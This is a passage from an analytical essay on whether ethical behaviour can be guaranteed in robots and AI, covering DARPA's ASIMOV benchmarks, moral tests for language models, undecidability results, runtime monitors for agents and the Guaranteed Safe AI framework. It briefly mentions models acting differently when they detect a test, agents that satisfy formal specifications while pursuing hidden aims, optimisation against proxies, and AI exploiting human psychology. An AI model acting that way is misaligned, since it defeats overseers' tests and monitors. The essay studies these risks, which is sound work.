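Neither survey describes an independent attempt to replicate a prototype's experiments or an outside audit. Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg came closest to a replication when they reconstructed the Rensselaer hospital example, but they repeated a proof, not a trial with a robot. The public's experiments with Delphi came closer to an outside audit. They were possible because anyone could type in a question, whereas repeating Winfield's trials would have required robots, an arena and a tracking system.

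Nallur argues that trust in these machines requires independent validation, and treats downloadable code as a condition for such validation. Somebody also has to run the code and publish what they find, and researchers probably had little reason to do so for a prototype that nobody planned to use.

Claims could also become stronger as other people repeated them. Nallur writes that researchers have used constraints so that people can be "guaranteed that robots will always obey the Laws Of War", and cites Arkin's 2008 paper, which presented lawful behaviour as an aim. Nallur then weakens this by adding that no known governor could judge whether an attack was proportionate. A reader who stopped at the first statement would think Arkin had achieved far more than he claimed.

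Military money paid for much of the work, including Bringsjord's and Arkin's, and Switzerland's defence department partly funded the survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues. Neither survey examines whether funding or press coverage influenced what researchers claimed. Arkin's case offers little support for such an effect, because he told his sponsor that his results were very preliminary.

### DARPA's ASIMOV programme

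The US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, has since tried to create the missing benchmark for weapons. Its *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) sets out a 24-month plan to measure how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how well an autonomous weapon performs in it. Contractors must turn the department's five principles for AI (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) into quantities that a computer can measure in simulation. The programme does not build weapons or write a formal standard.

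A government team checks the contractors' benchmarks on three measures:

- coverage, the share of scenarios and systems that the benchmark can assess;
- repeatability, how much small changes in a scenario alter the score;
- compactness, how few measurements the benchmark needs to keep 90% of its coverage.

A benchmark could do well on all three and still give high scores to weapons that behave badly. DARPA's plan has two partial safeguards. Advisers on ethics and law review the results from a human point of view, and the second phase may compare simulated data with data from real sensors.

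DARPA (2024) awarded seven contracts that December. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". But Kitware (2024), a software company and one of the contractors, announced that its tests, under a $3.9 million contract, would result in "a robust estimate of how ethical the system is".

*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Kitware and several of its partners on that contract, again with DARPA funding. A language model turns a written scenario into settings for a simulator, which then runs many variations. The benchmark divides the five principles into 135 observable behaviours, each of which a drone either achieves or fails in a given run. Each run has a difficulty from 0 to 100.

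In the paper's worked example, a drone has to identify vehicles, and the "ethical difficulty" depends on the time of day, rain, fog and altitude. These conditions can make a vehicle harder to see, but they don't make it harder to decide whether to attack one outside a school. DARPA had said it wanted to measure how weapons reason about ethical situations, not how well they detect objects. The main experiment came closer to DARPA's goal by varying the number of civilians and how near they were.

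Each condition gets its own rating, and the lowest becomes the difficulty of the run, so a flight through the thickest fog rates only 10 if there is no rain. This guards against overstating successes, because the drone gets credit only for the easiest condition. But it also means that a failure in thick fog counts as a failure in an easy run.

A drone can also raise its score by failing. Suppose a run tests three behaviours with difficulties of 30, 80 and 50. If the drone achieves all three, its score is the lowest difficulty, 30, with a confidence of 100%. If it fails the easiest, the benchmark excludes that behaviour and the score rises to 50, while confidence falls to 67%. Diller and colleagues report both numbers for this reason, but quoting only the score would make the worse performance look better.

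Diller and colleagues tried the benchmark on a simulated drone that searched for military targets, such as a mobile radar, in 215 configurations. The drone was good at telling civilians from enemies and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets near bystanders when it should have held back, even in configurations rated low in difficulty. Some of these may have been harder than they appear, given the rule about the lowest rating. The researchers concluded that nobody should deploy the drone where civilians are likely to be present.

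This result is useful, and Arkin's project produced nothing like it. The result came from measuring one specific behaviour and would have been just as clear without an overall ethical score. The benchmark's developers acknowledge that adapting it takes a great deal of expert labour, and that simulation can't measure some things, such as whether a physical kill switch works.

### Moral tests for language models

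Language models have made it much easier to test moral judgement, because a model can answer thousands of written questions without anyone translating them into logic. According to *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), some tests take their scenarios from philosophical theories, while others use crowdworkers' judgements or a web forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. A Google DeepMind benchmark for robots, also called ASIMOV but unconnected with DARPA's, still includes trolley problems among its dilemmas. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) explains that another part of the benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions that a language model wrote from what it could recall of science fiction.

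Many of these tests compare a model's verdict with a human one, and they are becoming less informative. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) warns that models are approaching the highest possible scores and that their training data may have included the questions. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, add that the scenarios usually point out the morally important features, that the tests reward verdicts more than reasoning, and that they seldom check whether a model recognises when it needs more information. They propose scoring five abilities:

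1. identifying the morally relevant features;
2. judging how important each one is;
3. giving moral reasons for its relevance;
4. combining these into a coherent judgement;
5. recognising what information is missing.

For the medicine robot, the fifth might mean asking whether the patient has already taken a tablet from somewhere else. This is closer to the problem that most prototypes avoided by having a person supply the facts.

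Researchers disagree about how well current models do. In *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) test the process of reasoning as well as its outcome. According to *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), they concluded that models remain limited when judged against human scoring guides. That paper's own experiments found that models match or exceed human experts at identifying and weighing moral considerations, and that even some smaller models do well when the questions elicit their abilities better. If that is correct, some low scores reflect how researchers asked the questions more than what the models can do. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* attributes such conflicts to the tests, because each defines moral competence differently.

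Researchers also dispute whether good answers are evidence of moral competence. Julia Haas of Google DeepMind and colleagues argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that existing tests do not establish it. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) explains what they call the facsimile problem, in which a model imitates the surface of moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Haas and colleagues see two further difficulties: moral judgement depends on many interacting considerations, and one model can answer from several incompatible moral viewpoints. The facsimile problem resembles Arnold and Scheutz's objection to imitation, but their remedy of explicit norms is hard to apply to a neural network.

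Haas and colleagues still want better tests. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one co-author works, quotes their view that competence is "likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". Because nobody can test every situation in advance, people need some basis for expecting good behaviour in new ones.

One partial check is whether irrelevant changes alter a model's answer. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reverses the order of the options in 1,267 scenarios. A model whose verdict changes with the order is unreliable, but one that always recommends the cruel option would pass. The paper therefore also uses 1,391 requests for everyday advice to test whether models side too readily with the person telling the story, and 709 fables to test whether they can identify the moral. It found that training models on their own moral arguments made them more decisive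 but still easy to sway. The fable test has clear answers because the fables have accepted morals, but a model that can identify those morals may still not know how to treat a patient.

Military tests use more realistic cases. *WARBENCH* (2026) gives language models 136 scenarios, some of which involve human shields, cultural sites or military targets beside protected buildings, much like Arkin's cemetery and convoy. But a written answer about a human shield does not show what the same model would do while controlling a drone, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Thomas and Hussain's complaint about conversation also applies here. The drone in Diller and colleagues' experiment could tell civilians from enemies but still often marked targets beside civilians.

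## Is a guarantee of ethical behaviour possible in principle?

Better engineering might remove many of the prototypes' faults, such as a missing rule or an overly crude grid. Miles Brundage, a researcher in AI policy, argued in *Limitations and risks of machine ethics* (2014) that machine ethics still could not guarantee ethical behaviour, although it might make it more likely in some situations. He attributed this to the nature of ethics, the limited computing power of machines and the complexity of the world. He also thought that even a complete technical solution would not be enough to ensure good outcomes for society.

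### Wine, daisies and a locked car

*Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) shows how hard it can be to say what a good robot would do. In its example, an elderly person asks a home robot for a fourth glass of wine. Fetching the wine may harm the person's health, but refusing overrides their wishes.

*Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (Cave, Nyrup and colleagues, 2018) describes the underlying dispute in mathematical terms. If all values reduce to one, actions have a total ordering, so any two can be compared. If there are several values that can't be weighed against each other, the ordering is only partial, and some pairs of actions have no better option for a machine to find.

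This does not rule out every guarantee. Among a finite number of options, even a partial ordering leaves at least one that no other beats, and a machine could always choose one of those. It might bring the wine or refuse, but it would not bring the wine with a sedative in it. The bigger difficulty is that people disagree about which ordering is correct, so nobody can supply the one the guarantee depends on.

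Rules also depend on things that nobody writes down. Seo and Thorson, in *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs*, retell the playwright Jean Kerr's story about preparing for a dinner party. She told her three boys not to go into the living room, use the guest towels or leave their bicycles on the front steps. They obeyed all of these rules, but ate the daisies on the dining table. Kerr could have added a rule about daisies, but an adult guest would not have needed it. Seo and Thorson conclude that every written rule relies on further rules about when and how to apply it. For similar reasons, Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, thinks that machines are unlikely to have full moral competence, but that artificial moral agents may still be feasible in restricted areas of public morality.

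Winfield's e-puck illustrates Brundage's point about computing power. It dithered partly because it simulated only single actions, not sequences. Simulating every sequence over ten seconds, with a fresh choice among 30 actions each half second, would have required 30²⁰ simulations, or about 3.5 × 10²⁹, which no computer could run. But a rule to finish any rescue it had begun would have prevented most of the dithering without that search. Chess programs likewise play very well without examining every line of play. Limited computing power therefore rules out a guarantee of finding the best action in an open-ended situation. It does not rule out a guarantee for the medicine robot, because a model checker can search all five of its states almost instantly.

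The complexity of the world matters more in some settings than in others. Cave and colleagues imagine an automated factory whose processes are very complicated but whose only moral requirement is that all the machines shut down when a person enters the production floor. The ethics is trivial, and the only hard part is detecting the person. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins describe a harder case. A couple have been drinking at home, an argument turns violent, and the woman runs to her car to escape, but the car's breathalyser detects alcohol and the engine will not start.

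The breathalyser's reading was accurate and the rule is sensible, but the designers had not allowed for an emergency. An exception for emergencies would require the car to recognise one, and drunk drivers would soon learn to claim one. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins recommend restricting where people use such machines. They point out that nobody minds the unpredictable moves of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, because the game confines them. Such restrictions work for factories and board games but are much harder to apply on public roads.

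### The engineer in the switch tower

In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) constructed a case in which all the facts are available and one choice is clearly right, but no program can always find that choice, however fast the computer.

An engineer with a history of sabotage delivers the software for a railway switch, along with its complete source code. A robot guard must release her if the software will never send a train onto a track where people are working, and detain her otherwise. The guard has unlimited time to decide.

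The proof starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can solve it in every case.

1. Suppose a program *H* could always tell whether any given program stops on any given input.
2. Use *H* to build a program *D*. When *D* receives the text of a program, it asks *H* whether that program stops if given its own text as input. If the answer is yes, *D* runs for ever. If the answer is no, *D* stops.
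3. Run *D* on its own text. If *D* stops, *H* must have answered yes, in which case *D* runs for ever. If *D* runs for ever, *H* must have answered no, in which case *D* stops. Both are contradictions, so *H* cannot exist.
4. Now take any program *B* and input *y*, and write switch software that runs *B* on *y* and, if *B* stops, sends the next train towards the workers.
5. This software is dangerous if and only if *B* stops on *y*. A guard that could judge all switch software correctly could therefore solve the halting problem, so there can be no such guard.

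Requiring the software to always respond quickly does not help. Englert and colleagues describe a version that receives a signal of length *n*, simulates only the first *n* steps of *B* and then stops. Every run is short, but some signal will cause a disaster if and only if *B* eventually stops, and nobody can try infinitely many signals.

Rice's theorem extends this result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Writers on AI safety have applied it repeatedly. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) applies it to whether a program ever enters a "harmful" state. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies it to a "universal alignment verifier", which would decide whether any given program behaves safely. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability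 of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, also cite a survey of such impossibility results by Mario Brcic and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that anyone can control advanced AI.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a very short program that nobody can currently certify. It goes through the even numbers above 2 and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have neither proved nor disproved. If the program ever opens the safe, anyone who watches long enough will see it, but no amount of watching can show that it never will. Duties are even harder to check than prohibitions. If the rule is that every customer must eventually get an answer, no procedure can confirm compliance for every program that complies, or non-compliance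 for every program that does not.

These results are about the worst case. Englert and colleagues concede that the troublesome cases may be rare and artificial, and Pérez-Acle's simulations on 2.2 million random programs suggest that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical". Englert and colleagues go beyond their proof when they conclude that autonomous weapons cannot always act morally. They proved only that a machine will sometimes fail if it must judge every possible program, which few robots have to do.

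They were careful not to say whether a human guard would do better. Passamonti (2024) argues that machines that learn moral principles from cases cannot reason as humans do, because of the halting problem. But the halting problem would distinguish machines from people only if people could solve problems that no algorithm can, and nobody has shown that they can.

### Programs built to be checked

A real railway could release the engineer and refuse to use her software. Engineers in general can also refuse software, because they do not have to judge every program that somebody might write. They can require programs to be designed so that they are easy to check, and they can reject any program that comes without a proof.

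Englert and colleagues recommend that manufacturers of intelligent machines supply a specification, the software and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. Checking a finished proof is routine, even if the proof was very hard to find. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant system once the systems are complex enough, and also recommends a separate proof for each case.

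Programmers already accept restrictions of this kind. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) points out that type systems, which limit how the parts of a program may fit together, make some properties decidable but reduce flexibility somewhat. In a language without open-ended loops or recursion, for example, every program stops.

Melo and colleagues accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, but they argue that builders can start from components proved safe and combine them in ways that preserve safety. If a system always stops and its inputs are *L* bits long, a checker could in principle try all 2^*L* inputs. That is about a million inputs for 20 bits but more than 10³⁰ for 100 bits.

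They therefore suggest a filter. A second program judges each output and replaces any that it rejects with a stock answer that it approves. The combined system can then never produce an output that the judge rejects, whatever the AI inside it does. This is a general form of Arkin's governor, and it gives a real guarantee under three conditions:

- The AI has to stop, or there will be no output to judge. Melo and colleagues note that running a model in a loop, as an agent, can break this condition unless the builder limits the number of steps.
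- The judge has to embody the right standard, which Melo and colleagues regard as the main practical difficulty.
- There has to be an acceptable stock answer for every input. A chatbot can usually decline to answer. An aircraft in an emergency cannot decline to land, and a robot that stands still may let somebody fall into a hole.

A checker that blocks every program not proved safe will also block some harmless ones. Pérez-Acle proves that any set of rules that never approves a dangerous program must fail to approve a harmless one of about the same length as the rules. This matters little in most applications. For example, a hospital that needs one program for its medicine robot can reject infinitely many others. Undecidability therefore rules out a checker that correctly judges every program, but it does not prevent builders from proving things about their own designs.

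### One false fact in a thousand

A much more ordinary problem is that every robot makes errors of perception. Suppose a robot's rule checker is perfect, but its sensors give it a false fact in one decision in 1,000, and the errors are independent. The chance of getting through *n* decisions without a false fact is 0.999^*n*.

| Decisions | Chance of no false fact |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
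| 10,000 | 0.005% |

A robot that decides every half second, as Winfield's did, makes 1,000 decisions in just over eight minutes. If its sensors give it a false fact about once in 1,000 decisions, it will more likely than not have acted on one by then, even if its reasoning is perfect. To have a 99% chance of avoiding this over 1,000 decisions, it would need sensors about a hundred times better, with one error in 100,000 decisions.

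Real errors are seldom independent. Suppose a dirty lens affects ten decisions in a row, so that 1,000 decisions form 100 independent blocks, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being bad. The chance of no errors rises to 90%, but the average number of false facts is still one per 1,000 decisions, because each bad block contains ten. In the extreme case, where a single fault would affect every decision, there is a 99.9% chance of no errors and a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 decisions are wrong.

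Correlated errors also make the usual remedy of adding sensors less effective. If two sensors each err once in 1,000 decisions and the robot acts only when they agree, independent errors would coincide at most once in a million decisions. But the second sensor adds very little if both fail in the same fog.

Many false facts are harmless. A medicine robot that mistakes the colour of a patient's dressing gown will still give the right dose. If only one false fact in 100 leads to a forbidden action, the chance of making 1,000 decisions without a forbidden action rises from 37% to 99%. Some errors make a robot refuse to do something it should have done, which is sometimes safe.

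None of these adjustments brings the risk to zero, so none of them justifies a promise that a robot will "always" behave ethically. They could justify a weaker promise, such as a less than 1% chance of any forbidden action in 1,000 decisions, but someone would have to measure the error rates where the robot will work, including how often errors occur together.

### Safe robots or moral ones?

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask why anyone should want to build a moral machine, leaving aside whether anyone can. They examine the reasons researchers have offered and find them all weak. For example, some say robots need ethics because they are too complex to predict, while others say ethics would help the public trust them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think it inconsistent to expect people to trust a machine that nobody can predict.

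They also point out that a machine can work in a life-or-death setting without making moral decisions. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, gives its assessment to a human operator, who decides what to do. If the aim is to prevent harm, they say, engineers should add safety features and call the results "safe robots". They want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

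The advice about names is good, because a buyer is less likely to misunderstand "never gives more than four tablets in 24 hours" than "ethical". But safety does not settle every case. Formosa and Ryan's *Making Moral Machines* lists three exceptions: when doing nothing allows harm, when one person's safety conflicts with another's, and when safety conflicts with a value such as a patient's autonomy. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, a joint reply by Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), the Andersons add that a robot looking after a small child might rightly push the child over to keep it out of the path of a car.

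Poulsen suggests combining the two approaches in an autonomous wheelchair. An impatient user can take over the steering and speed, which respects their independence, but the chair takes control back if they are about to hit something. Safety always has priority, so engineers could try to verify the collision rule without first settling how much independence is worth.

In his contribution to the reply, Winfield calls the moratorium premature because commercial development had not started. In the same reply, the Andersons describe their work as developing principles and practices that "ensure the ethical behavior of autonomous systems". This wording is stronger than the "help ensure" in their research papers, though it appears in a one-sentence statement of aims.

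Defenders of machine ethics have two better answers to Brundage than insisting on a full guarantee. The first is that a guarantee relative to a chosen code is still worth having. Formosa and Ryan observe that there is broad agreement on some codes, such as the rules of war and the principles of medical ethics, and that people make moral decisions without waiting for universal agreement. If a robot with a verified rule checker gives a patient a fifth tablet, investigators can concentrate on the sensors, the dispenser and the dose limit. Hospitals would value this even if philosophers continued to disagree about ethics.

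The other answer is that human conduct carries no guarantee either. Cave and colleagues, who cite Brundage's paper, write that the ability to reason about morality does not guarantee good decisions, "as humans so often demonstrate". Hospitals employ nurses without proof that they will never give a wrong dose, and rely instead on training, supervision and the threat of dismissal. Cave and colleagues think most researchers in machine ethics would claim only that their field can improve machines' decisions, and that claim is compatible with Brundage's argument.

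But they also explain why a human standard may be too low for machines. One nurse's bad habit affects one ward, whereas a small systematic fault in a widely used program can add up to serious harm. People have also had a long time to learn to predict and manage one another's mistakes, while machines can fail in situations where a person would not. The comparison with humans is a good reason not to demand a guarantee before using a machine, provided somebody has measured how the machine performs. It does not support a builder's claim that a guarantee already exists.

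### Which claims survive?

The arguments have very different effects on the four strengths of claim that a builder might make.

| Claim | Disagreement about ethics | Undecidability | False facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine always acts ethically | Defeats it | Avoidable in most designs | Defeat it |
| The machine always obeys a given code | No effect if the code is precise | Avoidable with a checkable program | Defeat it, unless true inputs are a stated premise |
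| The machine never chooses what it believes to be worse | No effect once people supply a ranking | Avoidable with a checkable program | No effect |
| The machine did well in tests | Leaves open what counts as doing well | No effect | No effect on the recorded result |

Brundage was right to reject the strongest claim, since either disagreement about ethics or false information would be enough to defeat it. The halting problem is the most mathematically impressive argument against a guarantee but the least damaging, because builders can usually design around it.

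The claim that a machine always obeys a given code can be true if the builder adds the conditions that the inputs are correct, the hardware works and nobody alters the program afterwards. None of the three arguments refutes the claim about belief, even without such conditions on the inputs, but only because that claim guarantees so little.

To guarantee anything about what happens to patients, a builder has to combine a proof about the robot's decisions with measured error rates for its sensors and motors, and even then can guarantee only a probability.

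## Do today's proof-based safety methods close the old gaps?

Dennis, Fisher and their colleagues verified programs that followed explicit rules. Most AI systems now learn their behaviour from data, and nobody can read a large neural network as a list of rules. Some engineers therefore leave the learned part unverified and prove properties of a smaller program that checks its actions. Arkin's governor had much the same design, but many of the newer checkers come from research on formal verification and computer security rather than from machine ethics.

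### A trolley near the stairs

In reinforcement learning, a program finds out by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. This can be dangerous, for example when a robot learning to move about falls down stairs. A shield is a program that blocks any action that would leave the machine with no way to stay safe. Engineers use a specification and a model of the machine's surroundings to work out which actions the shield should block.

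For example, a hospital trolley might be 8 metres from a staircase and moving at 3 metres a second. Each second it can increase or decrease its speed by 1 metre a second or keep it the same, and it then travels at that speed until the next choice.

| Choice | Metres covered this second | Further metres needed to stop | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up to 4 | 4 | 3 + 2 + 1 | 10 | Blocked |
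| Stay at 3 | 3 | 2 + 1 | 6 | Allowed |
| Slow to 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Allowed |

A checker that looked only one second ahead would allow the trolley to speed up, because it would still be 4 metres from the stairs a second later. But by then the trolley could no longer stop in time. Winfield's consequence engine had a similar weakness because it simulated only single actions.

As long as the model is accurate, the shield guarantees that the trolley never reaches the stairs, whatever the learning program proposes, even during training. But if a wet floor makes the brakes useless for one second, a trolley that kept moving at 3 metres a second needs 9 metres to stop instead of 6, and it falls. Engineers can add wet floors to the model so that the shield makes the trolley brake earlier, but only if they anticipate the problem.

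A normative supervisor is closer to machine ethics. Emery Neufeld and colleagues at TU Wien built one in 2021 around a theorem prover for a defeasible deontic logic, in which exceptions can override general rules. Before each move, the prover works out which available actions comply with a set of norms, and the learning agent takes the compliant action it rates highest. If none complies, the supervisor looks for the least bad one. The researchers tested it on the arcade game Pac-Man, with rules they called ethical, such as a "vegan" ban on eating ghosts.

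The logic is better suited to exceptions and broken rules than the logic in the 2006 hospital example. However, the game gives the supervisor the exact position of every ghost, so the tests did not involve uncertainty about the facts. Checking only one move at a time can also let Pac-Man walk into a corner where every move breaks a rule.

### Checking what a language model does

Since about 2023, developers have been connecting language models to tools such as email, databases and payment systems so that the models can work as agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) surveys 38 studies of formal methods for such agents. It finds that runtime monitoring, which checks actions while the agent works, is the most mature approach and the only one with demonstrated use in production. The guarantees from runtime monitoring cover only one step or a few.

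AgentSpec, which Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun published in 2025, shows how such a monitor works. Each rule names a triggering event, a condition and a response, such as stopping the action or asking the user. If the event occurs and the condition is met, the agent cannot continue without that response. The guarantee is firm but covers only the listed events. In the researchers' tests, the rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe runs by agents that write code, and all the hazardous actions in a set of household tasks.

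A language model also wrote a set of rules, which caught only about 71% of the hazards in the household tasks. The monitor enforced these rules as strictly as it enforced the human-written ones, so the shortfall came from the rules themselves.

Blocking bad actions does not always lead to a good result either. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* calls this problem the "verifier tax" and takes its main evidence from a study using τ-Bench, a test in which agents handle customers' requests. Intercepting most individually unsafe actions did not reliably make tasks end safely. For example, an agent might move a traveller to another flight by buying a new ticket and then cancelling the old one. If the monitor correctly blocks the cancellation because the agent lacks permission, the traveller has paid for two flights. Arkin's governor could fall back on not firing, but an agent halfway through a task may have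 no harmless way to stop.

Amazon sells Automated Reasoning checks, which translate a company's written policy, for example on refunds, and a chatbot's answer into logical formulas. A solver then tests whether the answer follows from the policy. In August 2025 Amazon advertised "up to 99% verification accuracy". This is a best-case rate of correct verdicts, and such rates come from testing. The solver's logic is exact, so most of the errors presumably arise when a language model translates English into formulas.

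An accuracy figure also doesn't show which errors the checker makes. If 10 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a checker that approves all 1,000 is 99% accurate. Later in 2025, Sam Bayless and colleagues at Amazon reported a more useful measure, a "soundness" above 99%, which means that their system hardly ever declares an invalid statement valid. But "valid" means only that the answer agrees with the policy as the system has formalised it, so a chatbot that correctly explains a cruel policy could pass.

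*Emergent Formal Verification* (2026) makes a much bolder claim. It presents a checker for five kinds of AI output and says that formal verification offers "mathematical guarantees that testing cannot". Its evidence that the checker works is itself a test, in which the checker made no errors in 135 cases. Even if those cases were typical of real use, the true error rate could easily be as high as 2%.

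The survey's most worrying finding is that when programs turn ordinary language into formal specifications, the results are usually well formed but often have the wrong meaning, so proofs built on them risk "false assurance". The medicine robot's programmer made this kind of mistake by turning "four a day" into "four since midnight", and a language model can now make it thousands of times. *FormalJudge* (2026), which describes another formal checker for agents, adds the risk that people who understand the method could design agents that satisfy every specification while pursuing hidden aims.

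### A model, a specification and a certificate

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a framework for much more powerful systems. The 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI. They argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a dangerous system, because testers may miss a failure and a system may behave differently when it detects a test. They want developers to provide a quantitative guarantee, which needs three parts:

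- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For the medicine robot, the specification might require the chance of the patient taking more than four tablets in any 24 hours to stay below one in a million. The world model would have to include the dispenser, the counter, the patient and the relative with the cupboard. The certificate would be a proof of this bound, in a form that a small, trusted program could check.

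The specification, world model and verifier cover the six premises behind a guarantee very unevenly. The specification depends on two of them, that the ethical code is right and that somebody has translated it correctly. Three more fall to the world model, which has to represent the sensors, the surroundings and the hardware. The verifier covers only correct reasoning, the premise that the older prototypes had already handled best.

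| Part | In the older prototypes | In Guaranteed Safe AI |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A small grid, a simulator or none, usually with correct sensors assumed | Covers all future effects that matter to the specification, erring on the side of caution |
| Specification | Rules or rankings chosen by the builders | Limits on risk, ideally settled by collective deliberation |
| Verifier | A prover, a model checker or a few trials | A certificate or a bound on the probability of failure |

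Probabilities were not entirely new, since Dennis and colleagues had calculated how often the second human falls into the hole on their grid. The real novelty is that the guarantee can allow for doubt about the world model itself. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case. Suppose engineers have proved that a system meets its specification for *n* steps according to the model, and have reason to think the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. They should then expect the system to meet the specification in the real world with a probability of at least

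(1 − ε)^*n*

With an ε of one in 100,000 and 1,000 steps, this is about 99%. The formula is the same as the one for false facts from a robot's sensors, but here the guarantee includes the uncertainty instead of leaving it as a caveat. That is a clear improvement on a theorem about a five-by-five grid. However, the proof cannot supply ε. Engineers have to measure or estimate it, and if they get it wrong, the 99% is wrong too.

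People are the hardest thing to model, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to understand. They suggest listing a set of things a person might do and proving that the system is safe for every one of them. This avoids the need to predict people, but the set is difficult to choose. Somebody will do something outside a set that is too small, but if the set includes everything a person could possibly do, the hospital trolley can never move, because a visitor might leap in front of it.

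The framework ranks ways of building each part by how much safety they would give if they succeeded. The scale for verifiers runs from 0, for no quantitative guarantee, to 10, for a proof short enough for people to read. Strong guarantees need at least level 8. The Liverpool group's proofs would reach level 9, which includes formal proof relative to a model, although the robot's timing was wrong in their grid. A high level on one scale therefore doesn't help if another part is poor, and Dalrymple and colleagues do require the world model to cover everything relevant.

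The framework's examples vary greatly in difficulty. One is translating a program into another programming language while proving that it still does the same thing, a task engineers can specify well. Another is a household robot whose specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans". This is close to Asimov's First Law, and the framework leaves others to define harm.

For a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring only that it never give advice it believes to be harmful, which resembles the Liverpool group's theorems about an agent's beliefs. But the Liverpool agents stored their beliefs as explicit statements that a model checker could read. Nobody has a reliable way to extract beliefs from a large neural network, so even this modest guarantee is harder to give now than in 2013.

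They also warn about proxies, which are measurable substitutes for something like harm. A proxy may work well until a capable system optimises for it, and then no longer match what people meant. One of their better suggestions is to specify the behaviour of the whole system instead of each part. It is very hard to define what it means for a car's neural network to recognise a pedestrian correctly, but fairly easy to say that the car must not hit one.

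### Dickson, Hatfield-Dodds and the replies

Nora Ammann, who co-authored the framework, answered its critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She considered the critiques by Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds the most substantial.

Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, it would be very difficult to get models and starting data accurate enough to prove strong guarantees about AI in the physical world. Dickson also thought that most advocates expected proofs of a zero failure rate.

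Martinez Suñe, who works on the British programme described below, replied that this was unfair to the framework, because a specification may allow some probability of harm and the verifier may give a bound instead of a proof of perfection. The correction is accurate, but it only partly answers Dickson, because a bound of one in a million also needs a very good model. A poor model may support only a bound too weak to be useful.

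In reply to such worries, Dalrymple and colleagues also argued that an AI system able to threaten humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so the world must be predictable enough to model. This seems too quick, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every plan the system might try. The system's own knowledge of the world might also be stored in a neural network in a form that no verifier could use.

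Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a tool that about a million developers use to test software. In a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds supported formal methods as one approach among several but thought many papers overstated what they could do, and raised three objections.

The first gap was that neural networks are far too large to verify. Even a small language model has billions of parameters, and proofs that treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact do not apply to the real program. The 2024 paper avoids this by proposing that the verifier check a system's outputs, so that nobody has to understand the network itself. This works when the output is a program or a plan for running a power grid, which people can analyse before using, but it helps much less with a conversation.

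Hatfield-Dodds next objected that a world model only moves the problem, since somebody then has to show that the model matches reality, and that engineers might do better to spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least states them. This is an advantage, and the older proofs had it too. But an explicit assumption is only useful if somebody checks it, and checking a model of society might take longer than the proof.

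Both sides discuss machines that make DNA. Hatfield-Dodds said that proving a sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The 2024 paper proposes a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens and, harder to achieve, a system that rejects any sequence that could be used to produce something harmful. Hatfield-Dodds's objection applies to the harder proposal. For the easier one, a list of banned sequences is a workable specification, though it does not cover pathogens that nobody has listed.

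The last objection was to using AI to write verified software instead of building general AI agents. Hatfield-Dodds liked the software but expected machine learning to outperform it at many tasks. A tool can also become an agent if somebody runs it in a loop, repeatedly asking it what to do next. Guaranteed Safe AI allows machine learning, because any kind of system can produce the output. In her reply, Ammann said the approach was meant for AI that might be unsafe to interact with directly because it could exploit human psychology. A commenter on her reply then asked what share of valuable work people could still do with such a system if they had to verify everything it produced. The answer probably depends on how much of that work is like programming.

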